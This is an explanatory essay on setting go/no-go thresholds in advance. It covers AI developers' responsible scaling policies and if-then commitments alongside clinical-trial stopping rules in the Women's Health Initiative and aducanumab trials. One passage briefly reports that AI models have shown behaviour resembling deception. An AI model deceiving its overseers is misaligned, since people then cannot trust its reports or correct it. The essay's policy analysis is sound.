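# Why go/no-go thresholds for deploying powerful systems are hard to specify in advance

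## What a go/no-go threshold is and why people fix one in advance

A go/no-go threshold is a rule, set before the evidence is available, for which findings permit a risky step and which forbid it. Launch teams use such rules to decide whether a rocket may fly, and clinical trial monitoring committees use them to decide whether patients should keep receiving a drug. Since 2023, several frontier developers, companies that train AI models among the most capable at the time, have published similar rules for when they may release a model and when they must stop building a stronger one.

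Some thresholds, such as a bridge's load limit, are easy to set because engineers can test the steel and look up how thousands of other bridges have fared. Setting a threshold is harder when the system is new, the harm has never happened, and the people choosing the number know they are partly guessing. They often have to choose one in advance anyway, because otherwise they will make the decision when the product is finished and waiting to be released.

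### The parts of a threshold

A usable threshold has five parts:

1. The quantity measured, which somebody must be able to obtain before the decision falls due: the air temperature at a launch site, the deaths in each arm of a trial, a model's score on a biology test.
2. The level of that quantity at which permission ends.
3. The standard of evidence, meaning how sure people must be about which side of the level they are on, and who has to do the proving.
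4. The action that follows, which may be a halt, a delay or extra protection.
5. The people who decide whether the system has reached the level, and the people who may revise the rule.

A go/no-go rule can fail through any of its parts, including its standard of evidence, though arguments about thresholds tend to focus on the level. Suppose a test leaves it unclear whether a model is dangerous. The release goes ahead if the rule requires proof of danger to stop it, but not if the rule requires proof of safety to proceed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several AI developers faced this uncertainty in 2025. They could not rule out that further testing would show a dangerous capability, so they strengthened their safeguards (measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as filters on its answers) as a precaution. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025)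 warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulators will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy delayed regulation.

The action a threshold triggers can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published rules, found that most companies word their promises to pause with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company with such a clause is still free to do nothing when a model reaches its threshold. To guard against vagueness, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model.

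### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under American aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers a required response. It serves as a measurable proxy for the thing people care about.

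Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why. Testers can measure what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate the harm it will cause, because there are few past AI incidents to count and any estimate of risk has to rest on modelling and expert judgement. But capability is only one part of risk. The danger from a model that gives good advice on pathogens also depends on how many people want that advice for an attack, whether they can get access to the model, and how well a society could contain an outbreak. Koessler et al. observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants. A threshold can also be too lax if society turns out to be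 worse defended than the drafters assumed.

Koessler and colleagues' remedy is to work backwards. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the routes from a capability to the harm, finds the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and adopts that level as the everyday rule. The logic is sound, but the steps draw on the same risk estimates that were too shaky to use directly, so the paper recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A capability threshold derived this way still depends on guesswork about risk, but the guessing happens when the threshold is drafted rather than when the decision is made.

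### If-then commitments and responsible scaling policies

Most of the AI industry's thresholds are if-then commitments, promises that if a model can do X, the developer will stop unless protections Y are in place. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's published set of such promises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave a general account of the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. METR asked developers to specify what level of capability they could handle safely with their current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable.

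METR wanted five things in a good policy: limits (the observations that would show it to be unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation procedures that catch early warnings, a response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability, so that outsiders can check compliance and nobody changes the policy hastily or secretly. The standard of evidence appears only in a parenthesis in the description of limits, as observations indicating that scaling is "(or strongly might be)" unsafe. What counts as reaching a limit therefore depends a good deal on how a company interprets "strongly might".

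METR's main example is biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would have to prevent any user from getting such help and any malicious actor from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to avoid deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop building such models until its security improved.

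Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, gave figures for a similar example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The threshold is a model that would give someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a "substantial chance", for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. An ideal test would give such people basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers could set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism instead, but that is slow and expensive, so they mostly ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task.

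An easy test can rule out a dangerous ability more reliably than it can confirm one. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to be much use as an adviser to a weapons maker, but testers learn much less from a good score, because the real task is harder than the questions. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near rather than waiting until it is plainly there. Someone must also judge in advance how wide the buffer should be.

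At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write policies along these lines, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. The public record of what happened when companies applied their policies is fullest for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### The case for deciding early

A company that has spent heavily on a model, and expects a rival to launch next month, has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make this a main argument for fixing limits in advance, because a company that has already committed itself to a level cannot so easily justify a more convenient one later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause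 if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and development continued. The post's author chose the triggers with hindsight, so it is weak evidence that a pause would have been right, but better evidence that people relax their expectations when nobody has written them down.

Fixing a threshold in advance also lets outsiders check whether a company has kept to it. Lawyers distinguish between a rule, such as a speed limit, and a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, describes a rule as getting its content before people act and a standard as getting it afterwards. A regulator, a journalist or an employee can check whether a company followed a rule, but the company's own staff will usually be in the best position to argue about whether it took reasonable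 care. This benefit is lost if the company can rewrite the test after a model fails it, which worried METR (2024). When a crude test indicates danger, the reasonable next step is often to pause and build a better test, but the developer will then be under intense pressure to build one that gives the result it wants.

Fixing a threshold in advance also gives a company time to prepare. Filters that determined users cannot get around take a long time to build, as does protection against theft by a capable attacker. If a company has named the ability that will require these safeguards, it can use its forecasts of when that ability will arrive to decide when to start work. Karnofsky looks back on his original goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and lists first the creation of "forcing functions", meaning pressure on a company to get its safeguards ready because it would be embarrassing to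 fall short of its own published standard. This pressure can work even if the company could break its promise, but only if the standard is clear enough for a shortfall to show.

METR also saw a political advantage. People who expect catastrophe soon and people who think the worry is premature can sign the same conditional promise, because the second group expects the condition to stay unmet for a long time. METR added that the tests have to be accurate enough. Otherwise, the two groups will have the same dispute later, over what a test result means.

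### The case against

People who set a threshold early do so when they know least. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warns that many of the tests and protections of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet. A fixed rule can forbid harmless cases and allow dangerous ones. Kaplow notes that rules generally take more work to create than standards, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. Writing a rule is therefore most worthwhile when the same situation recurs often, as with a speed limit, which governs millions of nearly identical journeys. That condition is harder to meet in frontier AI, where a developer releases a handful of models a year, each unlike the last.

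One alternative is to wait for more evidence. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind divides risks into those it will work on now and those it will defer until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. That evidence may show that a worry was unfounded or suggest a better remedy. DeepMind expects to foresee the deferred risks early enough to develop mitigations, provided that safety research speeds up alongside everything else. Much of the disagreement over whether to decide early or late is about whether this expectation is correct. If warning signs appear two years before the harm and safeguards take one year to build, a developer has time to wait and learn more. If the signs appear only one year before the harm and safeguards take two years to build, a developer that waits for the signs won't have the safeguards ready in time.

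Fixing a threshold in advance can also distort the evidence used to apply it. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company has a motive to produce low risk estimates if it must stop when its estimate passes a limit. Those estimates are usually uncertain enough to allow this. Capability thresholds have the same weakness. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old version had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

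Competition makes this worse, because a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. METR's 2023 text proposed an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted the other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Although the clause is transparent, it means the rule constrains developers least when competition is most intense.

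The usual reply to the problem of ignorance is to publish something early and improve it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace. This seems right for learning, since a threshold that nobody can change preserves the ignorance of the people who wrote it. But it conflicts with the first reason for having a rule, which is to protect against motivated reasoning. A threshold gives no such protection if its owner can change it in an afternoon. The fifth part of a threshold, which covers who decides and who may revise, has to deal with this conflict.

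### Two errors and a break-even point

Any threshold can produce two kinds of error. A wrong "go" allows a step that causes harm. A wrong "stop" blocks a step that would have been safe, and people lose its benefits for as long as the delay lasts. For evidence of a given quality, a stricter threshold leads to fewer wrong "go" decisions but more wrong "stop" decisions, so reducing both requires better evidence.

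The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the examples of malaria and lung cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor wants to be nearly certain a patient has lung cancer before starting it. Koessler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and recommend a wider margin of safety where the harm is large and irreversible.

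Weather forecasters have a formula for when to take a precaution. If the precaution costs C, and the bad event would cause a loss of L without it, then taking the precaution is cheaper on average whenever the probability of the event is greater than C divided by L. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, gives an example in which the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act once the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

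As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that delaying an AI model's release costs $1 billion and removes the danger completely. Releasing it could cause harm costing between $100 billion and $10 trillion. The top of that range is plausible, since Karnofsky cites an estimate that puts the output lost to Covid-19 by 2024 at $13.8 trillion. Evaluators put the probability of harm at 0.2%, and everyone accepts their figure.

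| Cost of the harm | Break-even probability | Expected harm at 0.2% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | $200 million | Release |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $2 billion | Delay |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $20 billion | Delay |

The break-even probability ranges from 1% down to 0.01%, a hundredfold difference, before anyone has tested a model. Two people who agree about how likely the harm is can therefore still disagree about whether to release. The figures also depend on the other assumptions. If a delay only halves the danger, each break-even probability doubles. If the company expects to pay for no more than $10 billion of the damage, its own break-even probability is 10%, far above the public's, so it matters whether the company or a regulator sets the threshold.

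One can average a range of possible harms to get a single threshold, but the average depends on how much weight the worst case deserves. Suppose the harm would cost either $100 billion or $10 trillion. With a 1% weight on the larger figure, the average is $199 billion and the break-even probability is about 0.5%. With a 10% weight, the average is $1.09 trillion and the break-even probability is about 0.09%. Evaluators who put the chance of harm at 0.2% would release the model under the first weighting and hold it back under the second, and they cannot determine which weighting is correct by testing the model's abilities.

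## Clinical trials: stopping boundaries in the Women's Health Initiative and aducanumab trials

Few go/no-go thresholds are as mathematically developed as the rules for stopping a clinical trial early. In most large trials, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or a placebo and compare the two groups after several years. The treatment may do harm long before then, so an independent data and safety monitoring board reviews the results at intervals and advises the sponsor whether to continue. Unlike the patients and their doctors, board members can see who is receiving the treatment. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, imagines a trial that ends with 200 deaths in one arm and five in the other. A board that had reviewed the results earlier could have prevented many of the 200 deaths.

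But a board that checks the data often will sometimes stop a trial because of a chance result. Ellenberg recalls that in the early days of trials, investigators reviewed their own interim results and commonly stopped as soon as a difference looked statistically significant. This made false positives more likely and the results less credible. Statisticians spent the 1970s and 1980s working out how a board could check the data repeatedly without raising the risk of false positives.

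### What repeated looks do to the error rate

Researchers express the difference between two groups as a z-value, which is the difference divided by its standard error (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it). If a treatment has no effect, z will land above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials, and researchers conventionally call such a result significant. The 5% figure holds only if they look at the data once. If a board looks at five equally spaced points and stops the first time z passes 1.96 in either direction, it will stop about 14% of the trials of a treatment that does nothing. With ten looks, it will stop about 19%. Five looks at separate sets of patients would give 23%, but each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

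The remedy is to require a z above 1.96 at each look. A stopping boundary is the value that z must cross at a given look before the board considers stopping. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same boundary at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. For K looks, their boundary at look k is a constant times the square root of K/k, and for five looks the constant is 2.04. Both schemes hold the overall false positive rate to 5%.

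| Look | Share of the data | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 |

The two schemes can lead to opposite decisions on the same trial. If z is 3 at the first look, a board using Pocock's boundary would stop the trial, and one using O'Brien and Fleming's would continue it. A trial that runs to the end and finishes with a z of 2.2 succeeds under O'Brien–Fleming and fails under Pocock. Both schemes have the same error rate, so planners can't use it to choose between them. They have to weigh the value of stopping early against that of a final test nearly as easy to pass as an ordinary one. Many prefer O'Brien–Fleming, because early results come from few patients and fluctuate.

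Both schemes also assume that the board knows beforehand how many times it will look at the data, but members may want an extra look if something alarming turns up. Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed in 1983 how to allow this with a method called alpha spending. The planners draw a curve showing how much of the 5% the board may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. With the simplest curve, a straight line, the board may have used 1% when it has a fifth of the data and 2% when it has two-fifths. If it then decides to look again at the halfway point, where the limit is 2.5%, it can use another 0.5%, and a computer can find the boundary that uses up that amount. Planners must fix the curve in advance but not the dates of the looks. The guarantee weakens if members choose the dates because of the results they have seen, since people who look again whenever a trend gets interesting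 will pick up more chance results.

Boards also stop trials that seem unlikely to succeed, which is called stopping for futility. The usual tool is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data to come. Write t for the share of the data collected, z for the current value, and θ for the final z-value one would expect, on average, if the treatment had some assumed effect. Then

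conditional power = Φ( (z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets.

Suppose a trial is half finished and z is 0.5, slightly in the treatment's favour. The planners gave the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect they hoped for, which makes θ about 3.24. If the remaining patients respond as the planners hoped, conditional power is about 51%. If they respond like the patients so far, θ is only 0.71 and conditional power is about 4%. A rule that stops the trial when conditional power is below 20% would therefore stop it under the second assumption but not the first. A futility rule needs to specify which assumption to use as well as the threshold.

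### The Women's Health Initiative trial and its boundaries

In the early 1990s, many observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative, sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested this in a randomised trial. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson, Prentice and colleagues, 2002) describes the design. Forty American centres recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and gave 8,506 of them a daily pill of oestrogen plus progestin and the other 8,102 a placebo. The investigators planned to follow them for 8.5 years on average. Heart disease was the main outcome, and invasive breast cancer was the main harm they monitored.

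Stopping boundaries for the Women's Health Initiative hormone trials were hard to set because hormones might prevent some diseases and cause others. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the statisticians invented sets of interim results, with various mixtures of benefit and harm, and asked each board member whether to stop, continue or remain undecided. They then built boundaries to fit the answers. Members cared most about heart disease and breast cancer. They did not want a benefit for bones to stop the trial, since doctors already expected one and the finding would change little.

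The resulting plan scheduled 15 half-yearly looks at the data before the final analysis, with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries at each. It allowed a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a benefit and a 5% chance of falsely finding harm, because the volunteers were healthy and the planners put protecting them ahead of confirming a benefit quickly. For harms other than breast cancer, the plan applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among several outcomes so that checking seven diseases does not produce seven times as many false alarms.

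The board would consider stopping only if the results crossed the boundary for one disease and a second measure, the global index, pointed the same way. The index counted each woman's first occurrence of any of eight events: heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), breast, endometrial or colorectal cancer, a hip fracture, or death from another cause. To support a stop for harm, its z-value had to be below −1.0, a test too lenient to use as a stopping boundary on its own.

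The statisticians first considered weighting each disease by the burden it imposes, but they could not agree on weights, so they counted every event equally. Equal counting is also a weighting, in which a broken hip matters as much as a fatal heart attack. But they chose it before there were any results, which Anderson and colleagues regard as perhaps the most important thing about the index, because nobody could later pick the diseases that made the hormones look good or bad.

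The planners also gave early events less weight, a decision that turned out to matter a great deal. They believed that hormones would take years to have their full effect, so any difference in the first year or two would probably be chance. An event's weight rose steadily from zero when a woman entered the trial to full weight after three years for heart disease and ten years for cancer.

### How the board used the plan

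The assumption about early events was wrong. In August 1998 HERS, a trial of the same hormones in women who already had heart disease, reported no overall benefit for the heart and a significant rise in heart disease during the first year. The interim data from the Women's Health Initiative showed signs of the same pattern, but the official test gave less weight to the early events in which it appeared. The board asked for a second set of statistics that counted all events equally, and received both sets from then on.

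By early 2000, the z-scores for heart disease and stroke on the equal-weight measure had passed 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but were not near their stopping boundaries. The written plan provided for stopping for benefit, stopping for harm or continuing. The board took a step outside the plan and had the investigators tell participants that the hormones seemed to be causing more heart attacks, strokes and clots, and that the trial was continuing because the overall balance of benefit and harm remained uncertain. It had them inform participants again in 2001.

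In spring 2002, at the tenth interim analysis, the z-value for breast cancer crossed its stopping boundary. The table gives z-values from data up to the end of February, reported by Anderson and colleagues, and hazard ratios from data up to the end of April, published by Rossouw and colleagues. Negative z-values indicate harm. A hazard ratio of 1.26 for breast cancer means that women on hormones developed it at 1.26 times the rate of women on placebo.

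| Outcome | Boundary for harm | z, early events discounted | z, all events equal | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer | −2.32 | −3.19 | −2.05 | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) |
| Coronary heart disease | −3.25 | −1.23 | −2.09 | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Stroke | −3.25 | −2.33 | −2.41 | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) |
| Pulmonary embolism | −3.25 | −2.17 | −3.23 | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) |
| Global index | −1.00 | −1.62 | −2.38 | 1.15 (1.03–1.28) |

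Breast cancer was the only disease to cross its boundary, and only on the measure that discounted early events. The hormone group had fewer breast cancers than the placebo group in the first two years and more later, so the discount made the trend look stronger. Had the planners counted all events equally, the value of −2.05 would have fallen short of −2.32, and the plan would not have called for a discussion of stopping at that meeting. Pulmonary embolism would also have missed its boundary, by 0.02. The rule gave a clear answer in 2002, but that answer depended on a guess about timing that the planners had made years earlier and that had already proved wrong for heart disease.

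That does not make the stop a mistake. The statisticians ran an unscheduled analysis with two more months of data, and the test statistic for breast cancer was still past the stopping boundary, at −2.92. The board met on 31 May and unanimously recommended stopping because the breast cancer result, together with some increase in heart disease, stroke and clots, outweighed fewer fractures and a possible reduction in colon cancer. The trial was also unlikely to show the heart benefit it was designed to detect. Rossouw and colleagues calculated that even if hormones began cutting heart disease by 55% for the rest of the trial, the conditional power to show a benefit was under 10%.

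The added risk to any one woman was small. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about 8 more breast cancers, 8 more strokes, 8 more lung clots and 7 more cases of heart disease, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Over the trial's 5.2 years, roughly one in a hundred women taking the hormones had an event from the global index that she would otherwise have avoided. Critics questioned whether the breast cancer finding was real, partly because the published confidence interval just touched 1.00, the value for no effect. Rossouw and colleagues had published the simpler equal-weight analysis because it was easier for readers to follow. Anderson and colleagues later conceded that this choice, meant to discourage people from reading too much into the results, had left room for these doubts.

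### A stop with no boundary crossed

A parallel trial tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. The board let it continue in 2002 because the risks and benefits looked about even. At the thirteenth look, in autumn 2003, the z-value for stroke was −2.54, just short of the boundary of −2.79. The global index was neutral, and the women on oestrogen had had fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, fewer breast cancers. The board could not agree whether to continue. The institute convened a separate committee to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004, citing the strokes and the lack of any benefit for the heart.

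The trial had not met the written plan's criteria for stopping. The decision to stop is defensible, since the stroke hazard ratio was 1.41, the same as in the first trial, and continuing was unlikely to reveal a heart benefit. But that defence relies on evidence from outside the trial and a judgement about what was still worth learning, and the boundaries included neither.

The board's members published an account in 2007, with their chair, the statistician Janet Wittes, as first author. According to Ellenberg's summary, staff of the institute, which was paying for the trial, saw the interim data and participated fully in the board's meetings. They refused to let the board discuss its recommendations without them, and at times pressed it to make a particular recommendation. Ellenberg points out that many outside experts depend on the National Institutes of Health, the institute's parent body,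 for research money, so they may hesitate to insist on advice its staff dislike. The institute has since changed its policy to allow private sessions.

The numbers were therefore the most firmly fixed part of the arrangement, while who decides was much less settled. Ellenberg generally thinks boards should treat boundaries as guidelines but apply them unless something unexpected makes the balance of benefit and risk less clear. She argues that a board that ignores a crossed boundary because it doubts the effect can be so large should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start. This seems the right test, and the board's changes in the first trial mostly pass it. The board added statistics because another trial had revealed a danger its plan had missed. It rejected proposals to redefine the outcomes because the case for them came mainly from the trial's own data, and changing the outcomes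 to fit that data would have raised the error rate.

The 2002 stop also affected WISDOM, a similar trial in Britain. WISDOM's investigators wanted to continue, and its steering and data monitoring committees supported them. *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)* reports that the UK Medical Research Council nevertheless closed the trial in October 2002 after reviewing the American results and other new evidence.

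Researchers still disagree about whom the Women's Health Initiative results apply to. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, notes that most participants started hormones long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher, and that later analyses suggested a different pattern in younger women. The stopping boundaries concerned the average effect across all participants, so a board could correctly stop the trial without settling whether a 52-year-old should take hormones.

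### Aducanumab and the futility rule

The hormone trials stopped because of harm. The trials of aducanumab, Biogen's antibody against Alzheimer's disease, stopped because the drug seemed not to work, and the company then decided that it did.

Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with more than 1,600 early-stage patients. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. The main outcome was a score based on interviews with the patient and somebody who knew them well. A clinician rated six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3 each, for a total of 0 to 18, with higher totals meaning worse impairment.

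The plan called for a futility analysis once about half the patients could have completed the 78 weeks. The trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that the analysis used data pooled from the two trials to predict the remaining results. Pooling makes sense if the drug has the same effect in both, which one would expect of trials with the same design. If the results diverge, the worse trial lowers the forecast for the better one.

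The results of EMERGE and ENGAGE did diverge. In March 2019 the analysis met the criteria for futility and Biogen ended both trials. By October it had analysed a larger dataset, including results that came in after the futility analysis's cut-off, and announced that EMERGE had succeeded. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that over 78 weeks in EMERGE, the score rose by 1.74 points in the placebo group and 1.35 in the high-dose group. The difference of 0.39 points is 22% of the decline on placebo, or about 2% of the whole scale. In ENGAGE neither dose helped, and patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

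Biogen argued, according to *Comparative Analysis of Aducanumab, Zagotenemab and Pioglitazone as Targeted Treatment Strategies*, that the futility analysis had used a less accurate statistical approach and that the fuller data showed a benefit. The trial investigators attributed the two trials' different results to dosing. During the trials Biogen had twice changed the protocol so that more patients could reach the highest dose. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE achieved full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE, because the two trials had enrolled patients at different rates. The patients who had finished by the time of the futility analysis had mostly joined before the changes, so on this view the analysis used patients who had received less of the drug to predict how the high-dose treatment would perform.

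Sceptics blamed the override. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* stresses that one arm of one trial met its endpoint and that confidence in the drug should be tempered. A second trial matters because it reduces the risk of a chance result. If a drug does nothing, and each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring it, at least one of two trials will favour it about 5% of the time, while both will do so about 0.06% of the time. Researchers also found the dosing explanation after they had seen the results. *Clinical trials of new drugs for Alzheimer disease* reports that some ENGAGE patients who received the high dose did decline slowly, but this came from an exploratory analysis of a subgroup. Patients who reach and stay on a high dose may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the drug.

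Both sides have a point, because whether Biogen should have stopped the trials is a separate question from whether the drug works. The futility rule was badly specified. It assumed that the two trials would agree and that early and late patients would be similar, and Biogen had undermined the second assumption by changing the doses. But a faulty futility analysis shows only that the company should not have stopped. The evidence on efficacy was still one positive trial and one negative one.

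The stop also prevented the collection of much of the evidence that might have settled the matter. Only 874 patients completed EMERGE and 938 completed ENGAGE, a little over half of those enrolled. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* notes that a smaller trial, on how to continue treatment safely in patients with a common side effect, ended in July 2019 for the same reason. Biogen reversed its conclusion within seven months but could not recover the missing data. This loss counts against the view, common among planners, that a mistaken futility stop is the less serious error because it saves money and spares patients pointless infusions.

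In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its advisory committee whether EMERGE, viewed on its own, provided strong evidence that aducanumab was effective. Eight members voted no, one voted yes and two were uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug the following June through accelerated approval, which allows approval based on a surrogate, a measure that regulators think is reasonably likely to predict benefit to patients. The surrogate was the removal of amyloid, which aducanumab had achieved in both trials, but in ENGAGE it had done so without slowing patients' decline.

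The approval required another trial to confirm the benefit. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would give up the drug and end that trial, saying it wanted to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments. When sales stopped later that year, it was still unclear whether aducanumab worked.

The aducanumab case involved three standards of evidence. Biogen set the futility rule in advance and later rejected it. It also set the test of success in advance, and one trial met it while the other did not. The FDA then used a standard that the advisory committee had not voted on. There were reasons for each step, but a company or regulator that can switch standards after seeing the data is not bound by any of them.

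### Exaggerated effects in trials that stop early

Even when a board follows its rule exactly, stopping a trial early can make an effect look larger than it is. If a trial uses the five-look O'Brien–Fleming boundaries described earlier, and the treatment works exactly as well as the planners hoped when they gave the trial 90% power, the average z-value at the second look would be about 2.05, but the boundary is 3.23. A trial can stop there only if chance has inflated the estimated effect to at least 1.57 times the true one. About one trial in eight would stop at that look. By the fourth look, the boundary is low enough that a trial can cross it even if its estimate equals the true effect.

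*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) measured how much trials that stop early exaggerate a treatment's benefit. It compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. The relative risk, which is patients' risk on treatment divided by their risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials. If the completed trials showed a 20% cut in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with few events, and it appeared whether or not the trial had used a formal stopping rule.

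Several statisticians, including Wittes, replied, and Ellenberg sets out the main objections. Trials that stop early obviously show larger effects than trials of the same treatment that do not, because boards stop trials when they observe a large effect. The bias in a properly monitored trial is small, and statisticians have methods to correct it. Once a treatment has been shown to save lives, it is also hard to justify keeping patients on a placebo to measure its effect slightly better.

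The first objection considerably weakens Bassler's comparison. If trials with results inflated by chance stop early, those that run to the end tend to understate the effect, so the gap between the two groups exaggerates the bias from early stopping. The finding is still a good reason to distrust a large effect from a small trial that stopped very early, but a poor reason to abolish stopping boundaries. A boundary helps a board judge whether an effect is probably real. Anyone who needs to know the size of the effect, such as a doctor weighing cancer against fractures, should expect it to be somewhat smaller than the estimate from a trial that stopped early.

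### Why advance rules can work in trials

Despite these problems, clinical trials come closer than most fields to having thresholds that people can set years ahead and then use, in large part because trials have control groups. In the hormone trial, 166 women on the pills developed invasive breast cancer. Researchers could not have told from that number alone whether the pills were to blame, because breast cancer is common among women in their sixties. They could tell by comparing it with the 124 cases in a slightly smaller placebo group. Earlier observational studies, which compared women who chose hormones with women who did not, had led researchers to expect a heart benefit that never appeared.

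Randomisation also makes it possible to calculate error rates. If chance alone decides who gets the drug, a statistician can work out how often a harmless drug would cross a given boundary, so the 5% holds even if nobody knows how the drug acts on the body. The probability of the opposite error, missing a real harm, is harder to calculate because it depends on how big the harm is and when it appears. The planners of the hormone trial had to guess at both, and the board had to revise the part of the plan based on their guess about timing.

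The calculation also requires an outcome that can be counted. Breast cancer is a good endpoint because it has a date and a laboratory can confirm it. In the hormone trial, central reviewers agreed with 98% of local doctors' diagnoses of invasive breast cancer. They agreed with 84% of heart attack diagnoses, which was still enough for a useful comparison. Aducanumab's endpoint was an interview score, and the dispute was over a difference of less than half a point. Even if that difference was real, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was large enough to matter to a patient.

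Harm in a trial also tends to appear gradually. The hormone trial produced about 19 extra events a year for every 10,000 women, so the board could track the harm over ten interim analyses and stop the trial when the evidence was sufficient. Breast cancer rates in the two groups did not diverge until about the fourth year. A board can act on such evidence only because the early injuries are limited in number and leave time to prevent later ones. A stopping boundary would be useless if the first sign of harm were a catastrophe affecting everyone in the trial.

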